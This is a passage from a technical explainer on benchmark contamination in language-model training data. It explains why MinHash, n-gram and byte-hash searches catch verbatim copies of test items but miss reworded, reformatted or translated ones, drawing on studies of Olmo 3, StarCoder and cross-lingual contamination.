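Exact copies can also remain in training data when a developer has a tool suitable for finding them. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid, for instance showing who lives in which house and owns which pet. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of its puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Among puzzles with grids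 of 4 by 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. They came across the exact copies while using embeddings to look for reworded ones.

The puzzles are long and the copies were word for word, so any of the n-gram rules above should match them. The search must have missed them because of what it covered or how the software ran. When training the base model, the Olmo team concentrated on decontaminating the middle stage, and these copies entered later. A software fault could also be responsible, as when a preprocessing error caused an early version of decon to leave SQuAD items in the data. The Olmo team has since fixed the ZebraLogic problem.

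It is hard to tell how much the copies helped. The instruction-following model scored 18% on ZebraLogic after its first round of fine-tuning, 28.4% after a second round that used pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the second round's data and attribute its gain to generally better reasoning. They think the last gain, of 4.5 points, probably comes from training on the test puzzles. They may be right, but reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning, and the model gained more than twice as much in the previous round, with no copies found in its data. Settling the question would require repeating the training without the copies.

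### MinHash on 83 software benchmarks

The largest test of MinHash for this purpose is *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), which searched for 83 software engineering benchmarks in the training data of StarCoder, a 2023 code model with a public corpus. The benchmarks cover tasks such as writing functions, repairing bugs and reviewing changes, in Python, Java and C or C++.

The researchers chose MinHash with banding because it works on both code and ordinary text, needs no training, and was already the usual way to deduplicate code. For each language, they compared the benchmark samples with StarCoder's files in that language. Python had 46,000 samples and 12 million files, and the other languages had similar numbers, for a total of about 1.7 trillion possible pairs. Banding ruled out nearly all of them. The program then computed the Jaccard similarity of the remaining pairs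 and flagged those above 0.7.

Zhou and colleagues used looser settings than those for deduplicating web pages. After small trials, they chose runs of only two tokens and a threshold of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.8. If the baker item and its light edit were each the whole of a file, the two files would share 15 of 19 two-word runs, giving a *J* of 0.79, which is above the threshold.

The program flagged 6,643 pairs, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 6,691. Eight people with programming experience then checked the pairs by hand. Two of them judged each pair independently and almost always agreed, and a third settled any disagreement. A pair counted as a duplicate if the two pieces of code were the same apart from formatting and comments, or if they did the same thing with some changes, such as different variable names.

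They confirmed 1,950 pairs, so the precision was about 29%. The results for individual benchmarks differed greatly:

| Benchmark | Samples | Flagged pairs | True pairs | Leaked samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 40 | 84 | 84 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | 912 | 667 | 513 | 55.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 59 | 53 | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | 2,520 | 2,175 | 221 | 8.7% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3 | 3 | 1.8% |
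| APPS | 10,000 | 240 | 193 | 1.1% |
| MBPP | 974 | 4 | 4 | 0.4% |
| CodeReview (Java) | 2,210 | 1,330 | 0 | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues print the rate for APPS as 10.8%, but they found 108 leaked samples out of 10,000, which is 1.1%.

SWE-bench and two sets of Java code reviews account for nearly four fifths of the false pairs, and without these three benchmarks the precision would be about 63%. Treating such benchmarks separately could probably raise precision a good deal.

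The average leakage rate was 4.8% for the Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. These averages weight every benchmark equally, regardless of size. QuixBugs, with 40 samples, accounts for more than half of the Python average, which would be about 2% without it. Across all the Python benchmarks, 606 of the 46,000 samples (1.3%) had leaked.

The matches often had simple causes. StarCoder's corpus contained a copy of the QuixBugs repository that had "QuixBugs" in its name. Most of the BigCloneBench matches also came from one repository. Many of the APPS matches came from collections of solutions to problems on LeetCode, an interview-practice website for programmers. SWE-bench consists of GitHub issues, which StarCoder's training data also included. Zhou and colleagues recommend that builders screen repository names before training. For a full copy like that of QuixBugs, this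 would work as well as hashing and take almost no work.

### The score gap on APPS

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether StarCoder did better on leaked problems from the test half of APPS, a set of programming problems that range from beginner exercises to competition tasks. The largest StarCoder model they tested, with 7 billion parameters, solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on a single try and 0.9% of the others. They conclude that leakage has a substantial effect on scores.

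The leaked group was small. Given three tries, the largest model solved 13.3% of the leaked problems, and two smaller versions each solved 11.1%. These percentages would match a group of 45 problems, with six solved by the largest model and five by each of the others. Even in a group that small, chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest model's score. It solved 2.2% of the other problems in three tries, and at that rate it would solve six or more out of 45 in fewer than one in a thousand such groups.

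A more serious objection is that a model may do better on the leaked problems because they are easier. Problems that many people have solved and posted online are likely to be well known and fairly easy. Zhou and colleagues did not match the two groups by difficulty, even though APPS labels its problems by level. The gap could also look smaller than it is. If the search missed some leaked problems, these ended up in the comparison group and may have raised its score.

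The pattern of successes doesn't look much like memorisation either. For all three models, the success rate on leaked problems doubled with two tries and tripled with three, which happens when a model solves each problem it solves in only one of its three attempts. A model that had firmly memorised a solution should produce it more often. The gap is therefore consistent with an effect of leakage, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of easier problems.

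### Why nobody knows the recall

People checked only the pairs that the program had flagged, which involved about 2% of the benchmark samples, so they could count the false matches but not the misses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have overlooked leaked samples.

Checking a random sample of the other pairs would not have helped, because with 1,950 true duplicates among 1.7 trillion pairs, a person would have to read about 900 million pairs to find one. A practical test would be to plant known copies, edited to different degrees, in the corpus and count how many the search finds.

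Because of the limit on *J*, the search must miss some test items copied into larger files. At a threshold of 0.7, a file can match only if it has at most 1.43 times as many distinct two-token runs as the benchmark sample. QuixBugs was an ideal case because its programs are separate files and somebody had copied them unchanged. An MBPP exercise is only a few lines long, so if a student pasted one into a file with ten other functions, the file would be too large to match. The 0.4% rate for MBPP may therefore be due as much to the search method as to the contents of the corpus.

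Zhou and colleagues also tried to detect leakage without the corpus, using StarCoder's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A model should predict text from its training data better than other text. But when they used perplexity to rank 1,300 samples, half of which had leaked, usually only 40% to 50% of the top-ranked samples had leaked, about the same as picking samples at random.

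## Why do these hashes miss a reworded item?

MinHash, SimHash, the forensic digests and the n-gram searches all measure how much two texts overlap as strings of bytes, characters or words. A reworded question may share hardly any of these strings with the original, so these methods can miss it. More hash functions or longer signatures don't help in that case, because they only make the estimate of the overlap more precise.

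### One changed word in every *n*

An n-gram survives an edit only if all *n* of its words stay the same. If somebody changes one word in every *n*, each run of *n* words includes a changed word, and the two texts have no n-grams in common. For a text of *m* words this takes *m*/*n* changes, rounded down. In the 18-word baker item, one change near the middle removes every 13-gram, two changes can remove every 8-gram, and three can remove every 5-gram:

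> A baker makes 12 rolls each morning and sells nine of them by midday. How many are left?

The new words are "rolls", "nine" and "midday". The other 15 words are the same as before and in the same order, so this is still closer to a light edit than to a paraphrase. Yet it contains none of the original's fourteen 5-grams, and any search that relies on runs of five or more words gives it a score of zero. MinHash with 5-word shingles does no better. With *J* = 0, the banding formula gives

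$P = 1 - (1 - 0^r)^b = 0$

for any number of bands and rows.

Longer questions don't escape the problem. A single changed word matters less as a text grows, which is why MinHash tolerates small edits to web pages. But someone who rewords a text changes words all the way through it, so the number of changes grows with the length. Suppose that each word stays the same with probability *p*, whatever happens to its neighbours, and that the order doesn't change. An n-gram then survives with probability $q = p^n$. If two long texts of equal length share a fraction *q* of their n-grams, their Jaccard similarity is

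$J = \dfrac{q}{2 - q}$

For *J* to reach 0.8, *q* has to be at least 0.89. The next table works out how many words can change under four rules, the last of which is the one Reflection used to decontaminate its training corpus:

| Rule | Share of n-grams that must survive | Words that can change |
|---|---|---|
| *J* of at least 0.8, single words | 89% | 1 in 9 |
| *J* of at least 0.8, 3-word shingles | 89% | 1 in 26 |
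| *J* of at least 0.8, 5-word shingles | 89% | 1 in 43 |
| At least 30% of 13-grams match | 30% | 1 in 11 |

These limits are about the same for a long exam question as for a book. Reflection's rule uses much longer n-grams than MinHash with 3-word shingles, but it tolerates more changes because its threshold is much lower. A real paraphrase usually exceeds all four limits, and it also reorders words, which breaks up more n-grams.

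### The paraphrased baker item

The bakery version of the item keeps far less of the wording:

> Every day a bakery produces a dozen loaves, 9 of which are gone by midday. What remains?

It has 17 words, 16 of them distinct because "a" occurs twice. Six of these also occur in the original: "a", "loaves", "9", "of", "by" and "are". The original has 18 distinct words, so the union has 18 + 16 − 6 = 28, and *J* is 6/28, or 0.21. The only two-word run in both texts is "9 of", and they have no three-word run in common. Ignoring capitals, and with 14 bands of 8 rows, these are the chances that MinHash would pair the two versions:

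| Shingle | Shared / union | *J* | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 / 28 | 0.21 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 3 characters | 22 / 138 | 0.16 | 6 in a million |
| 2 words | 1 / 32 | 0.03 | 1 in 80 billion |
| 7 characters | 2 / 158 | 0.01 | Practically none |
| 3 words | 0 / 31 | 0 | None |

The paraphrase has its best chance of reaching the final check when the hashes are built from single words. Dahir's looser arrangement of 16 bands of 4 rows would raise that chance to about 3%, but the pair would then fail the check, which requires a *J* of 0.8.

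Reflection used MinHash with seven-character shingles for a later stage of training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The team set the threshold at 0.95 and lowered it to 0.80 for samples that belong to an evaluation. It acknowledges that this method does not assess similarity of meaning. The paraphrased baker item's *J* would have to be about 60 times as large to reach the lower threshold.

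The other hashes also miss the reworded item. For SimHash, the cosine between the two sets of words is 6/√(18 × 16), or 0.35, which corresponds to an angle of 69 degrees. The signatures should agree on about 62% of their bits, compared with 50% for texts with no words in common and the 97% that Henzinger required. sdhash needs a shared run of 64 bytes, but the longest string the two versions share is seven bytes. TLSH counts short byte patterns, so it always returns a distance, but in texts this short the counts depend largely on letter combinations common in English.

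*SemHash-LLM* (2026), which proposes a way to deduplicate documents by meaning, gives the simpler example of one document about "automobile manufacturing" and another about "car production". According to the paper, they would have entirely different hash signatures, although they mean nearly the same thing. This is slightly overstated, since two long English documents always share some common words, but the baker item shows that common words contribute very little.

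### What a lower threshold would let in

One could try to catch the paraphrase by lowering the threshold to 0.2. The trouble is that unrelated short questions also share common words. Here is a problem about combinations, with 300 as its answer:

> A class has 14 girls and 11 boys. How many ways are there to pick two of them?

It has seven words in common with the baker item ("a", "and", "how", "many", "are", "of" and "them"), one more than the paraphrase has. Another question is about the same bakery but asks for a multiplication:

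> A baker sells 9 loaves each morning. How many does she sell in 12 days?

Both score higher than the paraphrase, whether the shingles are one word or two words long:

| Compared with the baker item | Same problem? | *J*, single words | *J*, 2-word shingles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Choosing two children | No | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Loaves sold in 12 days | No | 0.43 | 0.19 |

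So no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the other two. With 3-word shingles, the paraphrase and the question about the class both score zero.

Banding would also stop saving work. The 112 hash functions that make up 14 bands of 8 rows can instead form 56 bands of 2 rows. With single-word shingles, this arrangement would make the paraphrase a candidate 93% of the time, but it would make the question about the class a candidate 97% of the time. Two questions that each have 18 distinct words and share only four would have a 59% chance of becoming a candidate pair. If one passage in a thousand resembled a test item this much, a corpus of a billion short passages would yield more than half a million false candidates for that item alone.

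Ignoring common words, or giving rare ones more weight as the K2 Team's tool does, would rule out the question about the class. The paraphrase would then match the original on "loaves" and "9". But the multiplication problem also has both, plus "baker", "sells", "morning" and "12". Rare words mostly indicate what a question is about, and a benchmark or school workbook may have many different questions about the same thing.

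### A test with reworded questions

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They had a language model reword questions from three MMLU subjects in English or translate them into Chinese. They also had it rewrite HumanEval's programming tasks in Python or translate them into C and JavaScript. For each condition, they assembled 100 pairs that matched a test item with its reworded version, and 100 random pairs, then checked how well a search for shared 10-grams could tell the two kinds apart.

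They report the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$F_1 = \dfrac{2PR}{P + R}$

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that finds none of the true pairs scores 0. Yang and colleagues give 0.5 as the score for random guessing. The 10-gram search did well on unchanged copies and found nothing else:

| Test items | Unchanged copies | Reworded | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
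| MMLU, abstract algebra | 0.926 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU, sociology | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU, US history | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval | 1 | 0 | 0 (C and JavaScript) |

The search flagged none of the 900 reworded or translated pairs. However, Yang and colleagues defined a "rephrased sample" as one that has the same meaning as the original but is hard for existing checks to detect. The result shows that such versions exist for many test items, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary rewording would go undetected.

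One of their examples, from the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, is about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The original has 52 words and the reworded version has 54. The reworded version keeps the woman's name, the ducks, the muffins and the numbers, but the longest run of words they share is only four, and *J* is about 0.05 with 3-word shingles. This question is three times as long as the baker item, but the hashes are just as unlikely to find its reworded version.

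Rewordings also occur outside experiments. The test half of MATH, a set of competition problems, includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The training half includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The two questions share five of their 13 distinct words, so *J* is 0.38, which is high for a paraphrase. With single words as shingles, 14 bands of 8 rows would still pair them less than 1% of the time. Yang and colleagues found the pair by using a language model to compare questions.

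The scores for unchanged copies in the table also show that matching shorter strings causes more false alarms. A 10-gram search must find every exact copy that is long enough to contain a 10-gram, so scores below 1 should come from false alarms. If the search found all 100 copies, a score of 0.926 in algebra means 16 false alarms among the 100 random pairs, and 0.816 in US history means 45. Yang and colleagues illustrate the cause with two algebra questions that have the same answer options, the four combinations of "True" and "False". With their letters, the options make a run of 12 words, so they are enough on their own to produce a 10-gram match but not a 13-gram match.

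### Tests on other hashes

Yang and colleagues tested n-grams but none of the hashes. *H3D* (Mao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared five hashes that need no training: MinHash, SimHash, a fuzzy hash, Winnowing and FlyHash. Winnowing hashes all the n-grams in a text and keeps the smallest value from each short stretch, so two texts that share a long enough string also share at least one hash. FlyHash, modelled on how fruit flies process smells, computes many random combinations of a text's features and records which have the largest values. For comparison, the paper also included two hashes that compress embeddings.

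Mao and colleagues tested all seven hashes on two collections of scientific papers, one that distinguishes similarity in different facets of a paper and one that covers biomedical research. They used each hash to rank documents by similarity, and also measured how well it worked when they condensed the text. Throughout, they report that the five hashes computed from the wording were competitive at matching near-duplicates, while those computed from embeddings better preserved similarity when the content was rewritten but needed more computation.

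This is evidence that the weakness isn't limited to MinHash. But it doesn't give a rate of missed test items, because ranking related papers is a different task from deciding whether two short questions are the same. A scientific paper also has technical terms that are hard to replace, so it probably keeps more of its vocabulary when reworded than a question about loaves does.

Mao and colleagues also examined when different similarity measures rank pairs in the same order for a given hash. For example, the Dice coefficient is another common measure of set overlap and equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*). It rises whenever *J* rises, so it ranks pairs in the same order as *J*, and the question about the class would still rank above the paraphrase.

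### Clean results from string searches

A search that cannot find rewordings can still report that a dataset is free of test items. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which presents a collection of research-level mathematics problems, checked 28,112 texts against 1,097 questions from five benchmarks. No question shared a run of 14 words with the collection. To test the search, the paper added 71 problems from the collection to the list of questions, and the search recovered all 71 with a containment of 1.

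That is a good test of the software, and many developers report no similar test. But all 71 were exact copies, so the test did not show whether the software can find reworded items, and the team says its analysis does not detect paraphrased or translated restatements. Each record in the collection has both the original question and a self-contained version of the problem, which may help slightly by giving the search two wordings to match.

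*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes textbooks that a language model generated for training other models. The researchers discarded any book that shared even one 13-gram with a test item, which is the most sensitive 13-gram rule possible. The paper calls the resulting counts upper bounds on leakage, because even a partial overlap triggers the rule. They are upper bounds only on verbatim leakage, however, and the paper adds that the check does not rule out paraphrases. Paraphrases are a greater concern in generated textbooks than in web pages, because a model writing a textbook may well restate a familiar problem in new words instead of copying it.

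*DecomposeRL* (2026), which trained a model to verify factual claims, used MinHash with a threshold of 0.7 to remove duplicate claims. MinHash caught near-duplicates but missed paraphrases, so the paper also compared embeddings. A claim is often a single sentence, much like a short test item, which gives MinHash little text to compare.

### Reworded items in Olmo 3's data

How much this matters depends on how common reworded test items are in real training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for them in about 260 GB of *Olmo 3*'s training text, made up of 1% of the base model's data and all of the later training data. They retrieved the texts closest in meaning to each test item and had a language model judge whether each text was a semantic duplicate. By this count, 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and all of the MBPP problems had at least one duplicate.

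Those figures could be too high or too low. A test item counts as duplicated if any of up to 500 candidates, 100 from each of five datasets, is a duplicate. If the judge wrongly accepted one unrelated candidate in a hundred, it would accept at least one for nearly every test item. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared the judge with their own labels, it accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs they considered non-duplicates, so they had a stronger model re-examine the pairs it had accepted. A stricter count that includes only the closest match is much less prone to such errors. By that count, 28.4% of the CodeForces problems and about 90% of the MBPP problems have a duplicate.

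Spiesberger and colleagues, however, regard their figures as lower bounds, because the search left out 99% of the base model's data and the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training problem. For MBPP, whose short exercises resemble many others online, either count supports the view that nearly every test item has a duplicate. For CodeForces, the evidence that duplicates are common is stronger than the evidence that they affect three quarters of the problems.

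Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs and recorded how many each would have removed:

| Method | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-grams, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for *Olmo 3* | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (*J* of at least 0.8) with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
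| All methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The last row for MBPP also includes two methods designed for code. The CodeForces percentages are out of 1,150 confirmed pairs, so MinHash with 13-gram containment found one pair, the best single method found 75, and all the methods together found 125.

Before Spiesberger and colleagues searched the corpus, the *Olmo 3* team had already used n-grams to look for test items in part of it. Any copies that team removed could not appear among the pairs, so the percentages describe what remained after that cleaning. On an uncleaned corpus with more exact copies, the same methods would probably remove a larger share.

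MinHash is also at a disadvantage because many of the training texts include a worked solution, and the extra length can keep *J* below 0.8 even when the problem is an exact copy.

One of the published pairs falls one word short of a match in a 13-gram search. In the CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice may only choose a cake that is tastier than all those she has already eaten. The training version gives the same rules in a different order and in different words. The longest run of text they share is "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed 5000", which has 12 words. In plain text it is just over 50 characters long, so a search for 50-character strings could flag the pair.

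However, a match on that sentence would be largely accidental, because contest problems often include a similar limit on the input. The string methods may have removed some pairs because of stock phrases, which would also lead them to flag unrelated problems from the same website.

The rates for MBPP are lower still. These exercises are short, and a duplicate can be a piece of code with no problem statement. One test item asks for a Python function that finds the volume of a sphere. Its duplicate is a single C-style function that has a different name, uses a different variable and writes the cube differently, so the two share little text beyond the fraction 4/3.

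### How the definition changes the comparison

String methods look especially weak in these results because Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates broadly, including harder problems whose solution also solves the test item. For example, one MBPP item asks whether two lists share any element, and its duplicate asks for a list of all the shared elements. Checking whether that list is empty answers the first question. But the two questions ask for different things, so a string search that failed to match them would be working as intended.

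Most of the pairs are of this broader sort, as the breakdown by form showed. Only about 290 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs are near-verbatim restatements or paraphrases in the same language, which most people would recognise as the same question.

If all 125 pairs that the methods removed belonged to this group, the methods together would have found 43% of it, four times the published rate. This is the best case, since some of the 125 may belong to other groups. Even if all 125 were near-verbatim restatements, the methods would have missed about 51 of the roughly 176 restatements of that kind.

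For MBPP, near-verbatim restatements and paraphrases make up 21.5% of the pairs in the breakdown. If the same share holds for all the confirmed pairs, the methods together found at most about 3% of the restatements and paraphrases. A narrower definition of a duplicate would also lower the share of test items that have one, but the size of the drop can't be calculated from the breakdown, because one item can have several duplicates of different forms.

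The result for MinHash hardly depends on the definition. MinHash and 13-gram containment together removed one CodeForces pair, which is 0.09% of all confirmed pairs and at most 0.3% of the restatements and paraphrases.

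## What happens when a test item is reformatted or translated?

Rewording a question replaces most of its strings. Reformatting keeps the words but changes how they are laid out or encoded, so a program can often reverse it before computing hashes, a step called normalisation. Normalisation does little for a translated question, which has new words throughout.

### What normalisation restores

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, used a typical procedure to check a training corpus of 211 billion tokens. Their program converts text to a standard Unicode form (NFKC), lowercases it, splits it into tokens, drops common English words and then hashes runs of 13 tokens. Benchmarks and training documents go through the same steps, because any difference in processing would cause misses.

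NFKC is useful because Unicode often has several codes for what a reader sees as one character. For example, NFKC turns the full-width digits used in Japanese text into ordinary ones, and non-breaking spaces into normal spaces. But it doesn't merge curly and straight quotation marks, or some Arabic and Urdu letters that look nearly the same, so *UrduMMLU* (2026), an exam benchmark in Urdu, added rules for both. NFKC can also change the meaning of a test item, since it turns 10² into 102.

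Dropping common words can leave a short item with too few words to match. A typical list of common words includes eight from the baker item ("a", "each", "and", "of", "them", "by", "how" and "are"). The remaining ten words are too few to form a 13-gram, so a search of this kind would miss even an exact copy of the item.

The table lists common changes and what a program can do about them:

| Change | Example | Remedy |
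|---|---|---|
| Letter case | "A BAKER MAKES" | Lower-case everything |
| Spacing | Line breaks, double spaces | Treat any gap as one space |
| Punctuation | Curly quotation marks | Delete or standardise it |
| Unicode forms | Full-width digits | Apply NFKC |
| Markup | `**12** loaves` | Strip the markup |
| Order of answer options | "3" moves from B to A | Hash the question without its options |
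| Storage | Question and options in separate fields | Hash each field separately |
| Mathematical notation | `\frac{3}{4}` or 3/4 | Convert both to one notation |
| Numbers | "9" becomes "8" | Replace every number with a placeholder |
| Variable names in code | `sold` becomes `x` | Parse the code and rename variables in order |

Simple rules are enough to handle changes in case, spacing, punctuation, Unicode form and markup, and they work on almost any text. Fixes for the other changes depend on the item's format, and some create new errors.

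### Changes that simple rules leave in place

Suppose the baker item has four answer options: 2, 3, 4 and 21. Including the options and their letters, the item has 26 words and fourteen 13-grams. If a website shuffles the options, only seven of those 13-grams remain, although the question hasn't changed. Hashing the question alone avoids this. Xu and colleagues prefer to search for questions anyway, because a question is usually long enough to identify the item, while an answer may be just a number or the letter of an option.

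This doesn't work for a short question. One MMLU item asks, "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?" and offers turkey, bologna, corned beef and pepperoni. The question alone has ten words, so it contains no 13-gram. With the options it has seven, but all seven include "turkey" as option A, so any shuffle that moves "turkey" breaks them all.

Mathematical notation causes similar trouble. Stripping the symbols from `\frac{3}{4}` leaves "frac 3 4" instead of "3 4", and the extra word changes every n-gram that spans it. Number formats also vary by country. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek, which writes seventeen thousand five hundred as 17.500. Their scoring program removed commas and treated the point as a decimal point, so it marked five correct answers out of 1,100 as wrong. It would also have read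 3,5 (three and a half) as 35. A hashing program with the same rule would fail to match a Greek number with its English equivalent. To get reworded questions past a string search, Yang and colleagues changed the separators in large numbers and alternated between abbreviations and full terms.

Replacing every number with a placeholder would make the baker item identical to the version in which 9 becomes 8. This is an improvement only if the same problem with new numbers counts as contamination, which Yang and colleagues leave open. Their example is a pair of GSM8K problems about ages, one from the test set and one from the training set. They describe the two as differing only in their numbers, but the names and the order of the facts differ too. The longest run of words the problems share is eight ("What is the sum of the ages of"), and placeholders would not lengthen it.

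Code is easier than text to match after reformatting because a parser can rename variables consistently. But Yang and colleagues point out that someone can also insert instructions that never run, and that existing checks don't use compilers to remove them.

### Why byte digests suffer more

Forensic digests are computed without normalising the text, so even a trivial change of format can defeat them. Putting the baker item in capitals changes 60 of its 84 bytes, and the longest unchanged run is only four bytes, the number "12" and the spaces on either side. A word search that lower-cases its input still finds all eleven of the item's 8-grams.

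Changing the character encoding is worse. The usual encoding, UTF-8, stores each character of the baker item as one byte. UTF-16, also common, uses two bytes, one of which is zero for ordinary English text. The two files display the same sentence but share no two consecutive bytes. Every seven-byte window in the UTF-16 file contains zeros, so ssdeep cuts the file in unrelated places and hashes unrelated pieces.

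Compression has a similar effect. A ZIP file replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones and packs the rest into codes of different lengths, which don't line up with whole bytes. The codes depend on the surrounding text, so the same question can produce different bytes in two archives. In Raff and Nicholas's test on Android malware, ssdeep did better on the unpacked files. A program that compares words must first decompress and decode the file, so neither change affects it. An investigator could do the same before computing a byte digest, but would need to know each file's format.

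### Different questions with the same options

A search can also match documents that don't contain the test item. Many multiple-choice questions share the same answer options, such as "all of the above", "none of the above", "only the first" and "only the second". With their letters, these four options form a run of 18 words, which contains six 13-grams. If the question has 12 words, the whole item has 18 13-grams, and a third of them come from the options. Reflection's 30% rule would delete any training document with the same options, even if its question is different. If the question has 20 words, the share falls to 23% and the rule keeps the document.

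Exempting common 13-grams, as in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, or giving rare n-grams more weight, as for *Olmo 3*, reduces these false matches. Nguyen and colleagues filter out exam instructions and then delete from their index every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's own training questions. This removes most stock answer options, but if a training question repeats a test question, it also removes the test question's 13-grams, and the search can no longer find that item anywhere.

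*UrduMMLU* used a simpler rule to remove near-duplicates from its own question pool. Two items counted as near-duplicates only if their questions and their options both overlapped heavily.

Questions about images are an extreme case because they often follow a template and differ only in the picture. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a model that handles text and images, developers found that nearly every n-gram match on image data was false. They instead compared the images using perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike. This caught near-copies of ordinary photographs among about 950,000 benchmark images but also produced false matches on satellite and medical images, which vary less. The developers had to set thresholds for those by hand.

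### Translation into another language

Here is the baker item in Greek:

> Ένας φούρναρης φτιάχνει 12 καρβέλια κάθε πρωί και πουλάει 9 από αυτά μέχρι το μεσημέρι. Πόσα μένουν;

Only two of the Greek version's 17 words, "12" and "9", also occur in the English version. *J* is 2/33, or 0.06, with single words as shingles, about 0.02 with runs of three characters, and 0 with runs of two words. MinHash with single words and 14 bands of 8 rows would make the two versions a candidate pair about once in 400 million tries. Lowering the threshold would not help, since any Greek text of this length that mentions 12 and 9 would score just as high.

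Translation may change even the digits. A translator may write "a dozen" for "12", and Arabic texts often use Arabic-Indic digits, which NFKC does not convert to 0–9. A French translation keeps the Latin alphabet but shares hardly any whole words with the English apart from numbers, names and some technical terms.

N-gram matching can still find translated problems that are made up mostly of formulas. *Apertus* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, reports that n-gram matching found hundreds of translated benchmark problems. In its example, an English training sample and an Urdu test item have different instructions but the same mathematics, so the n-grams matched on the formulas.

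### Translation between programming languages

More survives when somebody translates code. Here is the baker's subtraction in Python and then in JavaScript:

```
def loaves_left(baked, sold): return baked - sold
function loavesLeft(baked, sold) { return baked - sold; }
```

The two functions share seven of 15 distinct tokens, counting punctuation, so *J* is 0.47, compared with 0.06 for the Greek translation. With runs of two tokens, *J* is 0.41, below the threshold of 0.7 that Zhou and colleagues used for code. The longest shared run is five tokens, too short for an 8-gram search to find. Longer programs usually share less with their translations, because each language has its own libraries and ways of writing loops, and a translator may also rename the variables.

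Translated test items are easier to find when the list of benchmarks to search for includes them. For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team searched for MultiPL-E, a set of HumanEval problems translated into other programming languages. It removed 1,144 matches for the JavaScript version, 148 for Go, 129 for C++ and 2 for Java, compared with 353 for HumanEval+ in the original Python. A search for the Python version alone would probably have missed most of the JavaScript matches.

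### Whether translated items affect English scores

A missed translation matters only if a model can use it to answer the original question. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested this by training two models on the test questions themselves. They translated three multiple-choice benchmarks into seven languages, trained a separate copy of each model on each translation, and then gave every copy the English test. The last column shows the lowest and highest scores among the seven languages:

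| Model and benchmark | Before | Trained on the English test | Trained on a translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.8% | 98.0% | 65.3–80.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 60.8% | 91.6% | 46.2–79.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MathQA | 42.0% | 97.8% | 81.7–95.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MMLU | 60.1% | 97.9% | 62.0–77.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 64.2% | 97.0% | 52.6–84.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MathQA | 39.0% | 95.6% | 77.0–90.4% |

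Training on any of the translations raised scores on MMLU and MathQA. On ARC-Challenge, half of the 14 scores fell, and Yao and colleagues suspect poor translations. European languages helped more than Asian ones on MMLU, where LLaMA3 averaged 76% after training on European translations and 68% after training on Asian ones. The gains were largest on MathQA, perhaps partly because most of its answer options are numbers, which look the same in every language.

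The LLaMA3 copies trained on translations seem to have learned the answers rather than the subjects. Yao and colleagues made MMLU easier by replacing each wrong option with the correct answer to another question, which would usually make no sense. The clean LLaMA3 improved from 63.8% to 90.1%, but those copies scored 9 to 43 points lower than on the original test, as one would expect if they recognised several options as correct answers.

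A test for memorised English text did not detect training on translated test items. Yao and colleagues gave LLaMA3 MMLU questions and measured how well it reproduced the answer options. The clean model scored 10%, the copy trained on the English items scored 73%, and the copies trained on translations scored 2% to 5%.

These results show that contamination can cross languages, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown. The models were trained on the test questions 36 times, far more often than a translated item is likely to appear in training data from the web.

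Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on English questions plus Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the MMLU test. English scores rose with each step for every model, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. Gemma's rise from 22.0% to 28.4% means little, because guessing would get 25%. No comparison group trained on Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with this kind of question. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer.

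Contamination can also spread from English into other languages. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), 56% of the dataset-language combinations in its survey of multilingual tests are based on translated content. An English page that quotes a question may therefore affect a model's score on the Greek or Urdu version too. In that survey, 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, so they have no second test for comparison.

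### Translating before matching

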